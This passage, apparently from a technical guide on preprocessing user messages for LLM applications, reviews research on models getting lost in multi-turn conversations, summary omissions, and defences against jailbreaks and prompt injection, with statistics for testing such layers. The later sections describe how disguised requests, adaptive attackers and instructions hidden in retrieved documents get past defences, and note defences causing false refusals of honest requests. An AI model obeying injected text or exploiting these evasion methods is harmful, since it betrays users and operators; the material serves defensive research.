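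Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, guessed the missing facts and then relied on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

The researchers then tested whether repeating the user's earlier messages would help. The table gives average scores over four of the tasks.

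| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final reminder recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 52% of GPT-4o's. A live system can't easily do this, because the user may always send another message. Repeating the earlier pieces in every turn is more practical, but it recovered only 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and colleagues put this gain at 15% to 20%, which matches the figure for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4o-mini.

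Even the figures for the final reminder are somewhat inflated. The conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reminder also told the model its earlier answers were wrong. The reminder also gave the model one more attempt, and each conversation was scored on its best answer.

The most useful comparison for a preprocessing layer is between the second and fourth rows. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received only the list, but 76.6 when a similar list came at the end of the conversation. The earlier conversation evidently still misled the model. A summary that replaces the history may therefore help more than one added to it, if the summary is complete. Laban and colleagues similarly advise users to have the model consolidate their requests and then start a new conversation with the result.

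### Results for newer models

Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy in such conversations. Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same split instructions with different settings. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o.

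Users also correct themselves and move on to new tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested the effect of these changes by starting with a complete problem and inventing a conversation that could have led up to it. The final request was always the original problem, so they could mark the answer in the usual way. The table gives GPT-5.5's percentage accuracy when each kind of change happened twice.

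| Change during the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Research with a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| User adds facts later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 |
| User corrects facts | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| User switches to a related task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 |

When the user added facts late in the conversation, GPT-5.5's mathematics score fell by only 3 points, though the user added facts only twice. Switching tasks did more harm than late facts in both mathematics and database queries. A switch is hard because some details carry over, as when someone finds a restaurant in Brooklyn and then asks to book it. A summariser that starts over with each new task would lose the restaurant.

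Tack and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 an accurate statement of the user's current request at every turn. On database queries with task switches, accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, closing two thirds of the gap to the single-message score. The statement came from the known task, so a summary written by a model would probably help less.

Researchers disagree about why models get lost. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to the models' lack of ability. They report that their method for closing this gap substantially reduces the problem.

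Some of Tack and colleagues' results support this view. When asked what the user currently wanted in the mathematics conversations, GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time after two additions, 96% after two corrections and 82% after two switches. Its accuracy on the problems was 97.0%, 96.5% and 87.0%, so it mostly failed where it also misidentified the request. But the database result suggests that misidentifying the request isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 remained 5 points short even when given the correct request.

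### When users take things back

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied withdrawn requests directly. They built a test called INTENTFLUX from existing tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries, table captions, document summaries and software commands.

The researchers divided each task into separate requirements, then added outdated information in two ways. The user either first gives a different value, such as another programming language, and later replaces it, or adds a constraint and later withdraws it. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the score, so a model couldn't follow the old request and still pass. A language model played the user and mixed the changes together. In its last message, it asked for the answer without restating the requirements. The researchers scored the result using the original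 task's marking method.

Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.476 on the easy version of 627 tasks and 0.384 on the hard version. The easy conversations contained an average of 0.95 replaced values and 0.61 withdrawn constraints, while the hard ones contained 2.24 and 2.50. Its score fell most on one set of programming tasks, from 0.582 to 0.273, and rose slightly on software commands.

The easy version already contains changed requests, so this fall doesn't show the full effect of these changes. A smaller test of 125 tasks shows it better. Of these tasks, 83 had answers that were either right or wrong. Gemini solved 79 of the 83 from a single message, 48 after an easy conversation and 33 after a hard one. The seven other models Zhang and colleagues tested also did much worse after the hard conversations.

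The hard conversations were also nearly three times as long as the easy ones, so the researchers checked the effect of length separately. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 with a single message and 0.734 when the user stated everything at the start and then confirmed it for many turns. It scored 0.469 in equally long conversations where the user changed something. Mathematics was the exception, with the score falling from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long conversations whether or not the user changed anything. For most tasks, though, a summariser that only shortens the conversation addresses a minor cause of the errors.

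### Keeping a list of current requirements

The same study compared ordinary summaries with STATEFORGE, a system that keeps an explicit list of active requirements. After each user message, a language model called the tracker adds, replaces or deletes items. It also deletes conclusions that depended on a deleted item. If a user changes the city for a dinner, the tracker should also delete the restaurant the assistant chose in the old city.

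STATEFORGE keeps the full conversation and inserts the list just before the newest message. A separate component records the required output format, and a final check can make the model answer again if the format is wrong. These are the mean scores for Qwen3.5-122B on the 125 tasks:

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, no help | 0.367 |
| Running summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
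| Compressed history (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| STATEFORGE | 0.467 |
| Full conversation plus a perfect list | 0.549 |
| Single message with the final task | 0.778 |

The two ordinary methods made little difference. An accurate summary can include both an old value and its replacement, leaving the model to work out which applies. STATEFORGE's gain of 0.100 is unlikely to be chance, but it recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Even a perfect list recovered less than half, which again suggests that the old conversation still misleads the model.

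The list itself may not have produced the gain. In a second run, STATEFORGE scored 0.428, while a plain recap with the same number of model calls and a similar amount of text scored 0.441. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 125 tasks. A developer could reasonably try a plain recap first because it's simpler to build.

The tracker's quality matters a great deal. In the second run, the score with a 2-billion-parameter tracker was 0.156, probably well below what the model would have scored without help. With a 9-billion-parameter tracker it was 0.399, too close to the largest tracker's 0.428 to tell the two apart. Training improved the smallest tracker substantially. Without such training, a small model may therefore write a list that is worse for the main model than the conversation it is meant to clarify.

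### Summarising only the assistant's replies

A layer can also shorten only the assistant's earlier replies and leave the user's messages unchanged. This addresses the model's tendency to rely on its old answers without the risk of losing or distorting what the user wrote.

Li and colleagues tested an extreme version by taking finished conversations, replacing every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers (50.9%) and made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong (14.7%). Some of these answers would have changed on a second run even if the earlier replies had been left in place.

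Blanking the replies raised overall accuracy from 69% to 75%, but it could make an application that already works well less accurate. If it fixed and spoiled answers at the same rates for an assistant that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, it would fix about 5 answers and spoil about 13. At those rates, it would lower accuracy for any assistant that starts above about 78%.

The effect also depended on the task and the model. Scores rose by 22 points for software commands but fell by 13 for programming, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall. In a smaller test, replacing the old replies with filler of the same length raised scores by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short version, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

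Mild shortening had more encouraging results on real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used logs of people talking to chatbots, keeping every user message but cutting each assistant reply to one sentence. With this shortened history, four models, from a small Qwen model to GPT-5.2, often answered as well as or better than they did with the full history. Removing the replies completely lowered quality modestly, and also removing the user's earlier messages lowered it a lot. Another language model judged the answers, so these results are less certain than those from tests with fixed answers.

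An old reply can cause an error in a later one. In one example, a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from the old code that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote correct code when the old code was removed from its context.

Some replies have to stay. In another example, a user had asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. With only a one-sentence summary such as "The assistant provided references", the model couldn't identify which one the user meant. Huang and colleagues also found that 36.4% of later user messages made sense on their own, and those need no summary of the history.

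### How omissions escape notice

Here is a short summary of the original warfarin message:

> The user missed tonight's warfarin and asks about taking two 5mg tablets tomorrow.

Everything in this summary is true, but it leaves out "NOT the 3mg", so the model has less reason to ask about the user's usual dose or warn them about mixing up two strengths.

A checker that compares each statement in the summary with the raw message would pass this summary. To catch an omission, it has to work in the other direction, starting from each fact in the raw message and looking for it in the summary. A developer can measure both faults on a sample of real messages:

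omission rate = needed facts missing from the summary ÷ needed facts in the raw message

distortion rate = summary statements that the raw message doesn't support ÷ all summary statements

Someone who knows the subject should mark the needed facts in the original message before reading the summary, because a fluent summary makes missing facts easy to overlook. Even a low omission rate per fact can affect many users. If a message contains ten needed facts and a summariser keeps each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, only about 82% of summaries (0.98¹⁰) will be complete.

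Published scores are only a rough guide to these rates, but they give reason for caution. GPT-5.1 made errors in stating a request 18% of the time after two task switches, and HIVE's compression step changed the meaning of about 27% of questions, according to HIVE's judge. For patients' text, the invented ages measured in *Same Illness, Different Voice* are an example of distortion, but not of omission.

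### What to keep word for word

Some short parts of a message can reverse or redirect the answer. The layer should copy these exactly, as protected spans, even when it summarises everything around them.

| Keep | Example | What a summary might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negations | "NOT the 3mg" | Drop the excluded tablets |
| Quantities, with their units and what they refer to | "2 of the 5mg" | Write "a double dose" |
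| Constraints and exceptions | "only if it's safe with warfarin" | Turn a condition into a plain request |
| The final question | "can i take 2 of the 5mg tmrw" | Replace it with a general question about missed doses |

A summary can copy a user's words exactly and still put them in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues found that models often put a corrected value in the wrong field of a software command. A structured list should therefore keep each value with its surrounding phrase and the number of the message it came from. For example, "2 of the 5mg (message 1)" is safer than separate entries for "2" and "5mg".

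When a user corrects a fact, the list should mark the old value as replaced, for example "missed dose: last night (message 4), replacing tonight (message 1)". If the tracker deletes the old value, nobody can later check whether it applied the correction properly. If two messages conflict and the user hasn't made clear which is right, the list should record both and the assistant should ask the user.

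The newest message should always reach the model in full, since it usually contains the question and any last correction. The layer can also keep the user's earlier messages in full if they fit comfortably within the amount of text the model handles well. Users usually write much less than the assistant does, so shortening the assistant's replies saves more space at less risk.

The four pharmacy messages would fit on a phone screen, so they don't need shortening. A short list of the current facts could still help a model that confuses the two days, but the developer should add it alongside the messages and test whether it improves the answers.

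## Using the same steps against deliberately disguised input

In a jailbreak, a user disguises a request that the model would normally refuse, such as one for help forging a prescription. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in a web page or document that an application later retrieves, hoping that the model will follow them instead of the user's request. Researchers have tried paraphrasing, rewriting and similar steps against both.

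A person whose disguised message is refused can change it and try again, which doesn't happen with accidental noise. If a layer has a 99% chance of stopping each disguised message, and the attempts are independent, a sender who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. A sender who learns from each refusal will probably do better. The layer's average performance on ordinary messages, or even on a fixed list of disguised ones, is therefore a poor measure of protection.

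In an adaptive test, the tester acts as a sender who can target the whole system, including the preprocessing layer. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) call this the "gold standard" for measuring robustness.

### Paraphrasing the message

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each message before the main model received it. The disguise was a string of near-nonsense that a program had optimised, added to a harmful request. A paraphrase should keep the request but lose the exact string. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

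| Model | Plain request | Disguised | Disguised, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing undid nearly all the effect of the disguise on Vicuna and Guanaco. A paraphrase can uncover a harmful request, but the main model still has to refuse it. Paraphrasing therefore did little for Alpaca, which fulfilled almost every harmful request even without a disguise.

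Paraphrasing a message takes one extra model call. It lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the messages that a detector flags. Their stricter detector, which looks for improbable wording, flagged about 9% of ordinary messages, so paraphrasing only those might reduce the average loss to about 1%. In the main test, the sender did not adapt to the paraphraser.

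### Why a rewriting model can be misled

A paraphraser is itself a language model, and it receives the developer's instruction and the sender's text as one sequence of tokens. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that language models have no built-in way to separate the two. Sarkar and colleagues' rewriter treated an honest message as an instruction when it carried out a "modify:" request instead of rewording it. Jain and colleagues found that a sender with full access to a paraphrasing model could also mislead it deliberately, though they expect this to be harder when the model is hidden.

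Instructions in a message can change what a model does with the text, but they can't change what a program that deletes invisible characters does. A developer who uses a model for this step should treat its output as untrusted, give the model no access to tools or patient records, and run the content filter on the text it produces.

### Voting over altered copies

Unlike spelling correction, SmoothLLM adds errors to a message. It makes several copies and randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each. The main model answers every copy, a checker labels each answer safe or harmful, and the system returns an answer with the majority label. This works against optimised attack strings because changing a few characters usually breaks them.

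If each of three copies independently has a probability *a* of getting a safe answer, the probability of a safe majority is:

P(safe) = *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*)

When *a* is 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90%. The same reasoning gives the other figures in this table:

| Chance of a safe answer per copy | 1 copy | 3 copies | 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

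Voting helps in the first row but does harm in the second. According to Maloyan's *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), voting helps only if the voters make mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time. Independence is doubtful when the same model answers every copy. In *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), majority voting over repeated answers to the same text lowered the success rate of one prompt injection only from 85% to 44%, because the injected text pushed most of the answers in the same direction. Using different models helps. In Maloyan's tests of attacks on a model that grades other models' answers, a committee of seven reduced the success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%.

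Robey and colleagues report that optimised strings succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, but less than 1% of the time once SmoothLLM used more than six copies. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of disguises written in ordinary language. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) restates the assumption behind SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee, which is that a disguise fails once a certain number of its characters change. This assumption is plausible for a nonsense string but much less so for a fictional story, which remains readable with a few typos.

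Processing ten copies takes ten calls to the main model instead of one. Answers also get worse, because the model receives deliberately damaged text. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore proposes alterations that preserve the meaning.

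Robey and colleagues ran an adaptive test by optimising attack strings against a stand-in for SmoothLLM, and the resulting strings were no more successful than before. The 2025 survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* credits SmoothLLM with some resistance to adaptive attacks. A different adaptive test produced much worse results.

### Back-translation and adaptive senders

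That test comes from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. Their own defence works backwards from an answer to a request, without using a second language:

1. The main model answers the raw message.
2. Another model reads only the answer and guesses what request would have produced it.
3. The main model receives the guessed request.
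4. If it refuses, the system refuses the original message. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer.

The sender has only indirect control over the answer, so a request guessed from that answer should be free of the disguise. The defence adds two model calls, and the second can stop after about 20 tokens, which is enough to recognise a refusal. With this shortcut, the average time for an ordinary request rose from 42 to 50 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 128 seconds for SmoothLLM.

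Wang and colleagues tested all three defences with a program that rewords a harmful request and uses the system's responses to improve the next attempt. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful requests stopped when the program refined its rewordings against the unprotected model. The second is the share stopped when it could refine them against the defended system.

| Defence | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna-13B |
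|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 64% | 8% |
| SmoothLLM | 70% → 28% | 98% → 82% | 76% → 2% |
| Paraphrasing | 78% → 64% | 90% → 54% | 80% → 4% |
| Back-translation | 88% → 76% | 98% → 94% | 94% → 56% |

On Vicuna, SmoothLLM and paraphrasing looked effective until the sender could adapt, but then offered no protection. Back-translation held up better but stopped only 56%. With 50 requests, the difference between 2% and 8% is only three requests and could be chance, but a fall from 76% to 2% could not. The scoring was also generous to the defences, because a judge rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and anything below 10 counted as a successful defence.

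The program made at most 60 attempts per request, which a determined person could exceed. The results of an adaptive test should therefore include the number of attempts and what the sender knew about the layer. Jain and colleagues argue that a sender who knows every detail is unrealistic for most commercial systems, but even a sender who knows nothing about the layer can learn from refusals.

On ordinary requests, back-translation lowered GPT-3.5's average rating from 8.71 to 8.60 out of 10, compared with 8.43 for paraphrasing and 7.35 for SmoothLLM. Vicuna's fell further, from 6.80 to 6.34. False refusals probably explain much of the drop, since the guessing model is prompted to choose the most harmful request that fits the answer. An answer about dangerous doses of warfarin could lead it to guess that the user wanted to poison someone. To limit such mistakes, the system ignores a guess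 if the original answer would be an unlikely response to it.

### Making the request explicit

"For a novel I'm writing, how would a character forge a prescription?" may be an honest question or a disguised one. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes a system that tries to tell the difference. A language model writes five versions of the message, each more direct than the original, which must keep the sender's aim and add nothing. Four small models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four scores for each text.

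- If any of the six texts scores 6 or more, the system blocks the message.
- If all six score below 3, the main model receives the raw message unchanged.
- In all other cases, the system compares the average score of the rewrites with the raw message's score. If the rewrites score higher, the main model receives the riskiest one with a warning. If not, it receives the raw message with a warning.

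Suppose the raw question about the novel scores 2.8 and the rewrites score 3.5, 4.0, 4.2, 4.8 and 5.0, an average of 4.3. The main model then receives the rewrite that scored 5.0, perhaps "How do I forge a prescription?", and will probably refuse. If the user really is a novelist, the layer has caused meaning drift for the sake of safety by removing the context that made the question reasonable.

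The system stopped an average of 91.4% of disguised requests to a version of Llama 3 8B with its safety training removed, and all of those to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the rewrites, it stopped only 50.7% and 64.5%. On 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, the two models refused 8% and 12%, about two percentage points more than without the system. These refusal rates don't measure whether honest users got worse answers because the model received a blunter question.

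The defence needs many model calls per message, with 24 for scoring plus those that write the five versions. The test covered only three fixed methods of disguise, and the sender had no access to the defence. The system also seems sensitive to its settings, since adding a fifth scoring model lowered protection against one method from 85% to 66% and raised false refusals from 8% to 32%. A developer who chooses different scoring models can't count on getting the published results.

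### Removing instructions from retrieved text

In a prompt injection, the user's message may be harmless. The pharmacy assistant might retrieve a product page where someone has hidden an instruction to recommend a particular brand. A layer that processes only user messages never receives that page. Ahmed and colleagues note that one such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

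The usual remedy is to remove suspected instructions before the model reads the text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) does this sentence by sentence, using a model that judges whether each one supports, contradicts or is unrelated to the user's task. *CausalArmor* (2026) gives a language model the user's request and the retrieved text and tells it to keep only relevant facts. *PISanitizer* (2025) adds that cleaning should take little compute compared with answering, and suggests that a small public model could do it.

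Legitimate documents contain instructions too. A patient leaflet might well include the sentence "Do not take a double dose to make up for a forgotten one". A cleaner that deletes commands could remove the sentence that answers the warfarin question. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), a classifier kept 93% of the clean text, but the models still followed 22% of the injected instructions.

Liu and colleagues compared several defences on questions about a paragraph, using Llama 3.1 8B. The scores are out of 100, and the times are averages over all their tasks.

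| Defence | Score, clean text | Score, injected text | Injections that succeeded | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 6 | 85% | 0.087 |
| Paraphrasing | 35 | 29 | 3% | 0.182 |
| PromptArmor (a language model finds and removes injections) | 64 | 5 | 81% | 0.088 |
| Detection, then removal | 70 | 63 | 0% | 0.157 |
| SecInfer | 72 | 64 | 0% | 0.612 |

Paraphrasing stopped nearly all the injections but halved the score on clean text, probably because the answers depend on the paragraph's exact wording. PromptArmor had almost no effect, but it added only a thousandth of a second, which is surprisingly little for an extra model call, so there may have been a problem with the set-up. Detecting injections and then removing them worked much better. One model checks for injected instructions, and a second component locates and deletes them only if the first finds any, which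 leaves most clean text untouched.

SecInfer leaves the text unchanged and has the main model answer five times, guided by varied instructions. For open questions, another model then picks the answer that best fits the user's task, so the defence adds four answers and one call to the judging model. Liu and colleagues also ran six adaptive attacks that assumed full knowledge of the defence, and no more than 6% of the injections succeeded on any task. Under two of the six attacks, however, the system rarely gave a correct answer.

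Ahmed and colleagues combine three defences: screening the user's message, giving retrieved text less authority than the developer's instructions, and checking the answer. Together, these reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single defence reduced it to 38.6%. The combination added a median delay of 61 milliseconds. The 5,080 test samples were prepared in advance, so the test didn't include attackers who adapt to the layer. The system also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. If 5 of every 1,000 messages were attacks, it would prevent about three successful attacks and flag about 48 honest messages. Sending flagged messages to a pharmacist would do honest users less harm than refusing them.

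## Deciding on, testing and running a layer

Whether to add a layer for accidental noise depends on two rates. The repair rate is the share of noise-caused failures the layer fixes, and the damage rate is the share of otherwise correct answers it spoils.

### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 10% are noisy, and answers 90% of the clean ones and 80% of the noisy ones correctly. If the 10,000 noisy messages had been clean, it would have answered 9,000 correctly instead of 8,000, so noise causes 1,000 failures. A layer that repairs half of these failures gains 500 correct answers. But the assistant also answers 81,000 clean messages correctly, and if the layer spoils 1% of those answers, it loses 810, for a net loss of 310. The layer breaks even if it spoils about 0.62% of them (500 ÷ 81,000).

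The damage is so large because clean messages outnumber noisy ones by nine to one. A gate can keep most of the clean messages away from the layer. If the gate passes 80% of noisy messages and 2% of clean ones, the layer repairs 400 answers and spoils about 16.

| Policy | Answers repaired | Clean answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer on every message | 500 | 810 | −310 |
| Layer behind the gate | 400 | 16 | +384 |

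These figures assume that the layer never spoils a correct answer to a noisy message. The general formula drops that assumption:

net gain = *N* × [*g* × *n* × (*r* × (*A* − *B*) − *e* × *B*) − *h* × (1 − *n*) × *d* × *A*]

*N* is the number of messages and *n* is the share that are noisy. *A* is the accuracy on clean messages, *B* is the accuracy on noisy ones, and *r* is the repair rate. The damage rate is *d* on clean messages and *e* on noisy ones. The gate passes a share *g* of the noisy messages and *h* of the clean ones to the layer. Without a gate, both are 1. If *e* is 1%, the same as *d*, the gated layer's gain falls from 384 to 320.

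The damage rate on noisy messages may well be higher than on clean ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) found that correctors left error-free sentences almost untouched but did much worse on ordinary test sentences. The paper suggests that an error can lead a corrector to change correct words nearby. Its score for ordinary sentences also counts missed errors, so it isn't a damage rate. In the example, the gated layer stops being worthwhile once it spoils about 6% of the answers to noisy messages that would otherwise have been correct.

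The clean messages that pass the gate are also probably atypical. A gate that looks for unknown words will pass messages with rare drug names, and those names are what a corrector is most likely to damage. If the damage rate on the clean messages that pass is 10% instead of 1%, the layer spoils 162 clean answers instead of 16.

The more often the model fails without the layer, the more damage is tolerable. The rewriter in *Rewrite What Matters* spoiled about 6% of correct answers, ten times the break-even rate in the example. It was still worth using on that test because the small model got about a third of the questions wrong without it, so there were far more answers to repair. At the same damage rate, rewriting every message in the example would spoil nearly 5,000 clean answers.

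### Testing whether a gain is real

To estimate these rates, a developer runs the same messages with and without the layer and counts the answers it fixed and the answers it broke. McNemar's test, which a statistician of that name published in 1947, checks whether the difference between the two counts could easily be chance:

*z* = (fixed − broken) ÷ √(fixed + broken)

If a layer fixes 30 answers and breaks 15, *z* is 15 ÷ √45, or about 2.2. By convention, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone produces one that extreme only about 5% of the time. When the counts are small, it's better to calculate the probability exactly by treating each changed answer as a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15, in either direction, has a probability of 3.6%.

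The test leaves out every message on which the two versions agree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates this with 20 tasks, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. Accuracy rises by 35 percentage points, but the test uses only those nine tasks. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time.

Comparing the two overall accuracies is a much weaker test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that it treats the two runs as if they used different questions. Suppose the 30 fixed and 15 broken answers come from 1,000 messages, so that accuracy rises from 85% to 86.5%. If we treat the runs as separate samples, the standard error, which measures how much the gain would vary by chance, is about 1.6 points, and the 1.5-point gain looks like chance. If we pair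 the answers, the standard error is 0.7 points, less than half the gain.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used a version of the test to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper also makes it worse. With over 20,000 benchmark questions, they could detect a drop of 0.3 points. In two compressed versions of a small Llama model, about 9% of answers switched between right and wrong, but only one version lost accuracy overall. A large number of changed answers is therefore not in itself evidence of harm.

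Some answers change without any change to the model. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original small model, or moved it to other hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its results flipped between right and wrong. Hu and colleagues measured 7.5% in their own repeat run. Chance flips don't favour either side, but they do hide small effects. Kübler and colleagues' formula for the test's sensitivity implies that, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number of messages needed is roughly:

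7.85 × share of answers that change ÷ (difference in accuracy)²

The ungated layer in the example changes 1.31% of answers and lowers accuracy by 0.31 percentage points, so detecting the harm takes about 11,000 messages. If another 7.5% of answers change by chance, it takes about 72,000.

The tester can reduce this number by skipping the second run for any message the layer leaves unchanged. The model receives the same input either way, so the tester can count the answer as unchanged. Kübler and colleagues similarly recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on an exam of 12,032 questions and removed those that always gave the same result, which cut the exam by almost half and kept most of the flips that mattered.

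A small sample with no damage is weak evidence that a layer is safe. If a layer spoils none of 100 correct answers to clean messages, its true damage rate could still be about 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even point of 0.62%, a tester needs about 485 such answers with none spoiled. None of the test messages should be ones that the developer used to write the layer's prompt or tune its gate.

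A fixed set of altered messages, used alongside real ones, helps to check each new version of the layer. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) starts with 716 one-line requests that set performance targets for computer services, and uses a language model to help write three messier versions of each. One version is a list with three to five typos and shortcuts such as "pls". A program checks that every version keeps the original's numbers, units and service names, so the right answer stays the same. Malformed requests also stay malformed, so the set can reveal a layer that silently turns invalid requests into valid ones.

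### Results by language, user group and severity

A good total can conceal harm to one group. Suppose the 30 fixed and 15 broken answers divide by language like this (invented numbers):

| Language | Fixed | Broken | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Spanish | 6 | 12 | −1.4 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 2.2 |

The layer clearly helps in English and probably does harm in Spanish, though 18 changed answers in Spanish are too few to be sure. The developer should turn it on for English only and test more Spanish messages.

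The same breakdown is useful for people who dictate, write in a second language or use a screen reader. But with many groups, some will appear harmed by chance. If a tester checks 20 groups at the 5% level and the layer harms none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. To correct for this, Kübler and colleagues take the group with the most significant drop and simulate how large the biggest drop would be if each changed answer were equally likely to have improved or worsened. This works best when the harm is confined to one group. Pooling all the groups is more sensitive when the harm is spread evenly.

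Errors also differ in severity. Suppose a pharmacist gives an ordinary error a weight of 1 and an error that could injure someone a weight of 20. If the 30 errors the layer fixes are all ordinary but two of the 15 it introduces are dangerous, the layer removes 30 points of error and adds 13 + 40 = 53. The pharmacist should choose the weights before the test and grade the answers without knowing which ones came through the layer.

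### Choosing a gate

A gate can be a list of languages, a limit on the share of unknown words, or a confidence score from a speech recogniser or search system. It should use much less computation than the step it controls. The developer should judge it by the net gain in correct answers. Detecting noise accurately is not enough, because many noisy messages don't need repair.

In the example, the gate sends 9,800 messages to the layer, 8,000 of them noisy. If the layer makes one language-model call per message, each additional correct answer takes about 26 calls. Without the gate, the developer would pay for 100,000 calls and get fewer correct answers.

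Deciding whether to rewrite queries for a whole collection or language is a sensible first step. The gate in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, which made that choice for each query, was not reliably better than never rewriting. The paper recommends leaving queries alone where the vocabulary is stable, as in personal finance, and rewriting mainly where names vary, as they did early in the pandemic. Shanian and colleagues found that no rewriting method was best on all three of their collections, so teams also need to test methods on their own data.

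### Giving the model both versions

The application can give the model both the raw message and the processed one. If a layer drops "NOT the 3mg" from the warfarin question, the model can still find it in the raw message.

The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) describes an entry in a competition on answering questions from documents over several turns of conversation. The entry used GPT-5.2 to rewrite each user's latest message so that it made sense without the earlier conversation. The table gives scores between 0 and 1.

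| Input | Search quality | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message | 0.3507 | not reported |
| Rewrite | 0.4144 | 0.5813 |
| Raw message and rewrite | 0.4150 | 0.5922 |

In Meng and Ilvovsky's system, rewriting messages helped the search a lot, because later messages often depend on earlier ones. Adding the raw message to the rewrite made almost no difference to the search but improved the answers by about 2%. They suggest that a rewrite alone can compress the question too much and bias it towards the rewriter's interpretation, while the raw message preserves the user's phrasing. The improvement is small, was measured on the data they used to develop the system, and depends partly on scores from the same model that wrote the answers.

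Before this competition, *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) described a two-step method in which one model rephrases and expands a question, and a second model receives both the original and the new wording. But when Mitra and Agrawal gave models a question and its translation together, accuracy rose in one test and fell in another, so developers should include the option of sending both versions in the paired test.

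The prompt should make clear which text is the user's own and which is an automatic aid, and tell the model to follow the user's text if the two conflict. Most messages are short, so including both texts adds few tokens.

### Checks, fallbacks and logs

A layer that can fail safely needs a fixed order of operations:

1. The gate decides whether to process the message. If it doesn't, the model receives the raw text.
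2. The layer marks the protected spans and processes the rest within a time limit.
3. A program checks that the protected spans are intact and that the output isn't empty, a refusal or an answer to the message.
4. If the layer fails any check or runs out of time, the model receives the raw text alone. Otherwise it receives both versions.
5. The application logs both versions, the gate's decision, the reason for any fallback, the time taken, the answer, and the version of every component.

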